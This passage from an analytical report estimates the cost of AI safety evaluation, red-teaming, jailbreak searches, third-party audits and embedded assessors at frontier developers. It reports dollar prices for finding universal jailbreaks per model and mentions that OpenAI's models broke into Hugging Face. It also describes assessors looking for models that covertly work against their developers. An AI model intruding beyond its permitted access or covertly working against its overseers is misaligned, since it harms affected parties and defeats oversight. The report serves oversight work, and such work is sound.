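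The price depends heavily on assumptions about what the attacker does. Timm and colleagues calculated a stricter version in which the attacker has to confirm that a technique works reliably and near-duplicates count for less. In the domains where random search had found a universal jailbreak, the stricter price was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. For an attacker who skips the quick first screen, it rose to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models did not change.

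For the two stronger models, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, based on the same rule of three as above. The bound is the same in every domain where random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't show which of those safeguards is stronger. It also applies only to random search. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, although such attacks can work better against strong safeguards. AISI's experts had broken pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, and at $150 an hour that work would cost far less than $14,000. OpenAI fixed those vulnerabilities before release, so the two groups tested slightly different systems.

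Other limitations make the prices too low in some ways and too high in others. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build, and they cover the use of the model but not the attacker's time. The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful responses in a sample checked by people, so there were probably more jailbreaks than the table shows. The team did not check whether the models' dangerous answers were accurate, and it tested the models only in conversation, without the tools an agent would have. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

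### When to stop

Red-teamers who price attacks in dollars can stop testing once the expected cost of finding the next serious flaw is more than a plausible attacker would spend. If each candidate attack costs *c* to try and a share *r* of candidates succeed, the expected cost of finding a flaw is *c*/*r*. After *n* failures in a row, *r* is probably below 3/*n*, so the expected cost is probably above *cn*/3. The tester has spent *cn* by then, so showing that an attack costs more than an attacker's budget *B* requires spending about 3*B* without finding a flaw.

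In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks a plausible attacker would spend up to $10,000, and each candidate costs $2 to try.

1. The red-teamers find a serious flaw after 300 candidates, at a cost of $600. The developer fixes it.
2. They start again and find another after 2,000 candidates, at a cost of $4,000. The developer fixes that too.
3. They try 15,000 more candidates, at a cost of $30,000, and find nothing. The success rate is probably below 0.02%, so the expected cost of the next flaw is at least $10,000, and they stop.

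The total is $34,600, and 87% of it pays for the round that found nothing.

This rule is weaker than it sounds, because an expected cost is an average and some attackers will succeed for less. If the expected cost is exactly $10,000, an attacker who spends $10,000 has a 63% chance of success. To be confident that this attacker's chance is no more than 5%, the developer in the example would have to spend about $585,000 on the final round instead of $30,000.

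The testers also have to search at least as well as the attackers. Suppose the developer used random candidates, and an expert attacker's candidates succeed 12 to 26 times as often, as they did in FAR.AI's test. The expert's expected cost, not counting time, is then between about $400 and $800 instead of $10,000. A developer worried about skilled attackers needs skilled red-teamers or a much higher target for its automated search.

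How large a budget to assume for the attacker is a matter of judgement. A lone criminal might give up after spending a few hundred dollars. In cybersecurity, buyers pay $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished software flaw, so somebody might pay as much for a jailbreak that helps find such flaws. The final round would then cost $150,000 to $300,000. If the attacker is a government willing to spend millions, the developer can't afford enough testing to satisfy the rule and has to rely on other measures, such as restricting who can use the most dangerous abilities.

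How much red-teaming is enough also depends on how easily competing models can be broken. Few attackers would spend $14,000 breaking Claude if they could get equally useful help from Grok for $58. A developer gains most from a long red-teaming search when its model can do something dangerous that no easily broken model can.

The stopping rule also needs a definition of a serious flaw, since red-teamers could keep finding trivial ones indefinitely. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however simple it is. A developer could apply the stopping rule only to flaws above a chosen score.

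### What has to be repeated

A developer can reuse much of its red-teaming equipment from one model to the next, including attacks, harmful test requests, grading software and automated attackers, though it has to keep adding to them. It can also replay every old jailbreak against a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such regression tests for GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

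Replaying old attacks can't reveal new weaknesses, so OpenAI also ran new red-teaming on Astra. FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok show why a new search is needed. Among the expert-designed candidates, ten were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that retested only biology would have concluded that the new model was safer.

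Results can also become outdated when newer models score higher. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, scored Grok 4.3 at 16 on its security index in July. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scored 93. The index uses its own method, so its scores can't be used to update FAR.AI's prices, but a buyer can't assume that the July results describe SpaceXAI's newer models.

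A change to the safeguards calls for new tests even if the model stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for everyone, trained a new filter and restored access on 1 July. US government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

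Anthropic described the flaw as minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The flaw still took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by transferring staff from other teams.

In the invented example above, each retest would cost at least $30,000, the price of the search that found nothing. A developer that released four models a year and made a total of six major safeguard changes between releases would need ten retests, costing at least $300,000 a year. Replaying 1,000 old attacks in each retest, at $2 per attack, would add only $20,000 a year.

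## What does a third-party audit cost, and who pays for it?

Auditors test a developer's models, read its records and question its staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting weeks would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that close, continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures. Few real prices exist to check them against, partly because several leading evaluators take no cash from developers and rely on donations.

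### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors have access to more information, spend more time on the audit and make fewer assumptions.

| Level | Duration | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
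| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system, mostly from outside, through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). They can compare several versions, read the model's raw reasoning and switch off its filters. They also interview a few key people but largely accept what the company tells them. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly this way in June. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire.

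At AAL-2, auditors check the company's statements against direct evidence. They repeat a sample of its internal tests, read records of past incidents, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. They also look beyond a single product, because a company might guard its public chatbot well while its own engineers use a riskier model with fewer restrictions. Auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

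AAL-3 auditors rely much less on trusting the company. They can examine any system or decision, look inside the models and read internal messages about safety. They also track how the company uses its computing power, because a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Several auditing organisations take part, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports.

At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Separate teams make surprise inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this much confidence to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

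In January 2026, the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It said heavy investment might make them possible in early and late 2027, respectively. The estimates for these levels are therefore guesses about work nobody has yet done. For the near term, the paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the frontier.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know what the work involves, but they also benefit if demand for it grows. METR's budget offers a rough check on the lower estimates. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including periodic risk assessment of AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies. Each company's assessment would cost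 $1.25 million if the $5 million paid for one such round, or $625,000 if it paid for two. Both figures are close to the paper's estimates, though the $5 million is what METR said it could use, not what it had spent.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access to internal systems that outside testers rarely see. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

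METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, so METR's independence matters more than if they could check the evidence themselves.

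OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the company's description of their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.
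- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and its cost does seem to belong partly to ordinary research and debugging.

The other three assessments cover only part of what an AAL-2 audit would. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI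 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Where the money goes

Most of the cost of such an assessment is probably staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, at 160 hours a month, the pilot will take 3,840 hours and cost $576,000 at the $150 an hour assumed in earlier sections. Keeping METR's six people at Anthropic full time for a year would cost about $1.7 million at the same rate. The true figures may be higher, because evaluators compete with AI companies for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that the companies' soaring pay makes it harder for METR to recruit.

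Secure access adds costs for both the developer and the assessor. Anthropic provides METR's team with equipment and workspace, and OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, devices and desks, so an assessment can cost a developer money even when the assessor charges nothing. The assessor also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. Such secrecy makes it harder for one colleague to take over from another, but assessors do face attacks. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

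The legal work is deciding what the assessors may examine and publish. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can vet the embedded staff and request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it, even in casual conversation, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

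These terms determine how much a developer gets for its money. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the models' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the agreed scope excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. Answering that question would need another investigation under different terms.

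An audit also takes up the developer's own staff time, which is easy to overlook because no one invoices for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on responses to more than two dozen questions about one part of an Anthropic risk report. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

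Suppose, using invented figures, that a four-month assessment needs a half-time coordinator at the developer (320 hours), two engineers for two weeks (160 hours), 30 one-hour interviews, and 90 hours of legal and redaction review. The total is 600 hours, or $90,000 at $150 an hour. That is about a sixth of the estimated cost of Apollo's staff, but some of those hours would come from senior researchers whose time the company values at far more than $150 an hour.

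According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that an assessment need not delay a release, because outsiders can examine a training run in progress. Publication of the findings may still have to wait. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

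In August 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, helped run a test that shows why secure access can be expensive even when the computing is cheap. An evaluator who sends questions to a model through its owner's API reveals those questions to the owner, which could then train its next model on them. The owner could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model, but would then risk losing its most valuable property.

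The test used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory and can prove which program it is running. Google DeepMind (2026) supplied the model, a small one called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software. The procedure had four steps:

1. Google and AVERI each submitted code, and both approved what the enclave would run. Software checked the parts that one side kept hidden, to make sure they could not send data out.
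2. The encrypted model and the encrypted questions entered the enclave, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.
3. The enclave ran the model on the questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions. Neither group of evaluators saw the model's weights, and Google did not see their questions or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

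The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, based on Nvidia's measurements of the chip rather than on the test itself. Even a much larger overhead would hardly matter, since 5% of a $1,000 run is $50, less than half an hour of expert work at $150 an hour. According to MINT Research's summary of the technical report on the test, the main expense was legal agreements and code review.

Later tests could reuse some of that work. If developers and evaluators adopted a standard contract and approved the same code, the legal and review costs would be largely fixed, and each further test would cost little more than its computing. A frontier model would be harder to test this way. Although Flash-Lite fitted on one chip, the engineers still found it too much work to rebuild all of its software from parts the evaluators could inspect, and AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google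 had checked. The evaluators also had to trust Google's own services to verify that the enclave was running the right program.

An enclave protects secret test questions, which makes it useful for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators. It can't replace interviews or a search of company records, so it would reduce only part of the cost of an AAL-2 audit.

### Who should pay

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge their clients. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it generally requests a fair market rate from the organisations it works for. This way, funding grows with the number of developers, and the companies that create the risk pay to have it checked. But an auditor who wants another contract may go easy on the client. Apollo's rules forbid payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments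 from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

Under these rules, auditors get no direct reward for a favourable report, but they may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to have varied sources of income, so that losing one client wouldn't ruin them. An auditor with five clients paying $1 million each would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left. But there are only about five frontier companies, so few auditors could have that many as clients, and they would need other income as well.

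An auditor funded by donations doesn't depend on the company it examines for income. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At $1 million each, yearly AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost $5 million a year, which donors could afford for now. But developers can't count on this money, because donors choose what to support and can stop giving.

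Donors may also have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, because it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Barnes once described METR as open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, up to half its funding, but METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule doesn't cover outside investors, so the public would also need to know what an evaluator's large donors own.

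Some critics object to evaluators' personal ties and beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long promoted AI safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not meet the standards required of accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator more independent. In a small field, a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

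Government funding lets auditors avoid depending on companies or wealthy donors. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself and has also given money to METR. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have political conflicts of interest, since they may want their own country's AI companies to succeed or may prefer not to publish an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political influence, and they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. They propose private auditors under public supervision, with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

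With pooled funding, developers would still pay for audits but would not choose their auditors. Suppose five developers each pay $1.5 million a year into a fund, and an independent body assigns an auditor to each. An auditor who writes a harsh report would still be paid and would not risk losing a client. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested both pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He cited financial auditing as a warning about auditors becoming dependent on the companies they examine.

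The main risk of a pooled fund is that developers could control its board and choose lenient auditors, which all of them might prefer even though they compete with one another. An outside body would have to appoint the auditors, and payments would have to be compulsory so that a developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report. Even so, a pool fits AAL-3 better than ordinary fees do, because Brundage and colleagues require payment at that level to come from a source other than the audited company.

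### Free computing and the power to refuse access

AVERI and METR refuse developers' cash but accept free use of their models. AVERI takes API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

Credits tempt an evaluator less than cash because it can't pay salaries with them. They also make sense when an evaluator tests the donor's own model, since charging for the test would only move the computing bill from one organisation to another. But an evaluator that uses free tokens for its everyday research would have to buy them if the developer withdrew the offer. AVERI receives credits from six companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. Publishing the value of the credits would let outsiders judge how much an evaluator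 stands to lose.

Even a well-funded evaluator needs access to an unreleased model, which only its developer can grant. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard can't stop developers from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The standard's employment check also misses pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the company it is judging. Gyges similarly notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there.

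Even an evaluator funded entirely by donors or taxpayers risks being shut out by a developer after a harsh report. A law requiring developers to admit auditors would weaken that threat, but developers would also have to lose the power to choose the auditor. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028, and a company that commissions its own audit can look for a lenient auditor unless someone else appoints one.

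## How large is the whole bill beside the cost of developing a frontier model?

On the assumptions below, a year of evaluation, red-teaming and auditing would cost a developer close to the frontier about $5 million. A company at the very front might need $40 million or more. Both sums are tiny beside the billions the leading companies spend on computing, but they would be a noticeable expense for a developer with a budget in the hundreds of millions. Releasing a model a few weeks late can cost more than all the tests.

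### The 2023 estimate

In December 2023, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by the policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimated what the strictest rules then under discussion would cost the developer of one general-purpose model. The estimate depends on the model's size, measured by the number of computing operations used to train it.

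| | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Published share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Between the two columns the cost of compliance grows about 1.7 times, while the investment grows about 33 times. The share therefore shrinks by a factor of about 19. (Dividing €823,662 by €60.7 million gives 1.36%. The published 1.34% comes from adding the cost of compliance to the investment first.)

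The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the developer's own evaluations by a third, so they take three months for the smallest model and 5.33 months for the largest. A larger model is also more likely to fail its first outside evaluation and need a second, and the largest needs a longer one. Documentation costs the same for every model. Investment in chips, other hardware and energy rises a hundredfold, in proportion to the computing, but staff cost €41 million whatever the size of the model, so total investment grows only 33-fold.

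That investment includes the full price of the chips, even though a developer can use them for several models. If the developer of the larger model counted only a quarter of the hardware's price toward that model, the investment would fall to about €536 million and compliance would be 0.26% of it, a share almost four times as large but still small.

Several of the assumptions no longer hold:

- The developer needed five extra staff for a few months. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, so the work now lasts all year.
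- An outside evaluation took at most 30 days of expert time, at $3,000 a day. Apollo Research's six-person, four-month pilot at OpenAI comes to 480 eight-hour days if everyone works full time.
- The memo had no separate budget for computing. It predates the costly tests in which a model works for hours as an agent.
- Nobody had yet trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the right-hand column was a projection. California's law now uses that number as its threshold.

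The memo also counted only what the law would have added to the testing companies already did. A 2026 budget that includes all testing should be higher for that reason alone.

### One developer's year in 2026

The low case in the table below is a company that is about a year behind the leaders, releases two models a year, and relies on existing tests. The middle case is a company close to the frontier with four releases a year. The high case is a leader whose models have become too capable for the existing tests.

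| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 2 people: $0.58 million | 5 people: $1.44 million | 30 people: $8.64 million |
| New tests | None | One suite: $0.40 million | Two suites, each built twice: $7.80 million |
| Test runs | One attempt per task: $0.01 million | Eight attempts per task: $0.14 million | Long agent tests: $3.00 million |
| Red-teaming | Two short searches: $0.03 million | Ten searches: $0.32 million | Four large searches and a contest: $6.10 million |
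| Outside audit | AAL-1: $0.30 million | AAL-2: $1.00 million | AAL-3: $5.00 million |
| Uplift trials | None | A quarter of one: $0.48 million | Two: $3.80 million |
| Monitoring after release | One person in working hours: $0.29 million | One person at all hours: $1.31 million | Five people at all hours: $6.55 million |
| **Total** | **$1.2 million** | **$5.1 million** | **$40.9 million** |

The numbers of people, releases and searches are assumptions. Most of the prices come from the evidence in earlier sections:

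- Staff cost $150 an hour, or $288,000 for a year of 1,920 hours. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,736 hours a year.
- The middle case buys one new suite at the price of the Virology Capabilities Test. The high case builds a $2.9 million biology suite and a cyber test containing $1 million of unpublished software flaws, then replaces both after six months.
- One pass through the nine benchmarks on Princeton's agent leaderboard costs about $4,400 per model, and eight passes cost about $36,000. The high figure is a guess based on Ben Cottier's view that thorough testing at the frontier might take millions of dollars a year.
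- For each release, the low case pays for a $5,000 random search and 80 hours of expert red-teaming. The middle case uses the earlier example of ten retests at $30,000 each, with $20,000 for replaying old attacks. The high case repeats OpenAI's automated search for every release, at $1.4 million each, and offers $500,000 in prizes.
- The audit prices follow Brundage and colleagues, with $5 million standing in for "several million" at AAL-3.
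- An uplift trial costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did. In the middle case, four developers share one.

The totals leave out the costs of secure premises, building safeguards, delay, and the hours that a developer's other staff spend answering auditors' questions.

Running the tests accounts for less than 3% of the middle total, so even if computing cost ten times as much, the total would rise by only $1.3 million. The price of labour matters far more, because the staff and monitoring lines make up over half of the middle total. The figure of $288,000 a year per employee is probably too low for a frontier company. In 2023 The Future Society found that Anthropic was already advertising up to €424,906 for a researcher on its red team. If each of these employees cost $1 million a year, the middle total would rise to about $12 million and the high total to about $78 million.

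Estimates of this kind have a poor record. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for developers of advanced models. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which comes to about $50,000 per company at $150 an hour. The head of a cryptocurrency payments firm predicted $570,000 to $815,500 per company, 11 to 16 times as much.

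Rinehart then asked three chatbots, which estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year, and concluded that official figures are probably too low. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and companies have an interest in making regulation look expensive. But government auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018 found large errors in both directions. The middle total of $5.1 million could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

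### The share of development spending

The evaluation bill's share of development cost depends as much on what counts as development as on the price of testing. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. The middle budget for evaluation would be about 85% of that. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from.

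Casper and colleagues recommend counting the whole project, including failed experiments and discarded versions. They would leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security risks, because counting it might discourage companies from doing it. Their definition of development also leaves out labour and hardware purchases, which make up nearly all of The Future Society's figure for investment. Two careful analysts could therefore reach very different figures for safety evaluation's share of the same company's development costs.

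The next table compares the three budgets with total development spending, including staff and computing. A company that spends $1 billion over three years spends $333 million a year, and the middle budget is about 1.5% of that annual spending. For a company that spends ten times as much, the share is a tenth as large. The last row uses Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure.

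| Spending | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion over three years | 0.36% | 1.5% | 12% |
| $10 billion over three years | 0.036% | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| $40 billion a year | 0.003% | 0.013% | 0.1% |

The 12% matters only if a company with $1 billion develops a model as dangerous as the leaders'. Most companies of that size would have less dangerous models and could use cheaper tests. But a company that caught up by training more efficiently would need the same tests as the leaders and have less money to pay for them.

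Frontier developers actually spend far more than the $1 billion and $10 billion in the examples. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You. OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, according to press reports summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The high budget would have been 0.12% of that.

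These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate spending on development. If only a quarter of Anthropic's $40 billion a year went to development, the high budget would still be 0.4% of development spending.

Safety testing's share of development spending has fallen quickly because that spending has grown so fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and today's middle budget for testing would have been 1.2% of that. Its computing spending has since grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. At Anthropic, a testing budget would have to quadruple every year to remain the same share of spending. Testing gets more expensive as models outgrow existing tests and become better defended, but there is no evidence that the total cost is growing that fast.

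Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). As a rough check, if half of its $40 billion a year goes to research and development, 6% of that half is $1.2 billion, about 30 times the high budget.

Most of that computing may not be for testing, since safety work also includes research on how to make models behave well. But if testing used only a tenth of it, the computing alone would cost $120 million a year, and the high budget would be far too low for Anthropic. That $120 million would still be only 0.3% of the company's spending on computing.

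Anthropic measured the 6% itself, over a single week. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure its total effort on safety. The budget above supports this, since most of its cost is people.

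### The cost of waiting

If a new model would earn its developer an extra $50 million a week, delaying its release by four weeks would cost $200 million in revenue, about 40 times the middle budget and five times the high one. Each day of delay would cost $7.1 million, more than the middle budget for a year.

An extra $50 million a week is plausible for a leading company. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second (Fortune, 2026) and $16.8 billion in the third (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Average weekly revenue was therefore about $400 million higher in the third quarter than in the second. New models account for only part of that increase, but $50 million is an eighth of it.

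A delay could cost the developer less than $200 million. The developer would have spent some of that revenue on running the model for customers, and if it had spent half, the loss would be $100 million. Some customers would buy four weeks later, and if the developer also replaced the model four weeks later than planned, it would get those weeks of sales back. Much of the testing takes place during development, so four weeks of tests rarely delay a release by four weeks.

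A delay costs more when a rival releases a better model first and customers switch to it for good, or when the delay holds up everything that follows. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in twelve months, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). If all of that growth had come four weeks later, OpenAI's revenue over the year would have been about $2 billion lower. That is an upper limit, because much of the growth didn't depend on the date of any one release.

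A small developer may lose no more by delaying a release than it spends on testing. DeepSeek's revenue is $400 million to $500 million a year, according to 金融界's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. If a new model raised that by a tenth, a four-week delay would cost about $3.5 million, less than the middle budget. Because the cost of delay grows with revenue, the largest companies have the strongest commercial reason to hurry their tests, even though they can most easily afford the tests.

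In the $50 million example, a large company would recover the cost of doubling the middle budget if the extra testers got each of its four models out even one day sooner. Cutting the budget would save little, so a manager who wants to save money will try to shorten the testing, either by hiring more people to run tests at the same time or by leaving some tests out.

Skipping tests can cause a longer delay later. At $50 million a week, the 19 days that Claude Fable 5 was off the market after its safeguards failed would have cost about $136 million in revenue. A developer facing a loss this large could justify the whole middle budget if that spending lowered the yearly chance of such a suspension by about four percentage points. More testing might not have prevented the suspension, since Anthropic had already put a great deal of work into the model's safeguards.

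### Does cost explain who tests little?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about their tests for four kinds of danger in models released in 2025.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception and other misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
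| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI), Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |

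A "yes" can stand for very different amounts of work. For biology, Anthropic used long virology tasks it developed with three outside organisations, and it tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. xAI relied mostly on public question sets and a public hacking benchmark. Meta disclosed that experts had designed tests for weapons risks but gave no details of the method. Even the three developers with a "yes" in every column left gaps. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind left out two of RE-Bench's seven research problems because of security concerns about internet access.

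At first sight, cost could explain the pattern. Three of the richest developers test in every area, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose documents show no testing in any area, are much smaller. The middle budget would be 1.0% to 1.3% of DeepSeek's yearly revenue and about 0.5% of Z.ai's, which 金融界 puts at about $1 billion.

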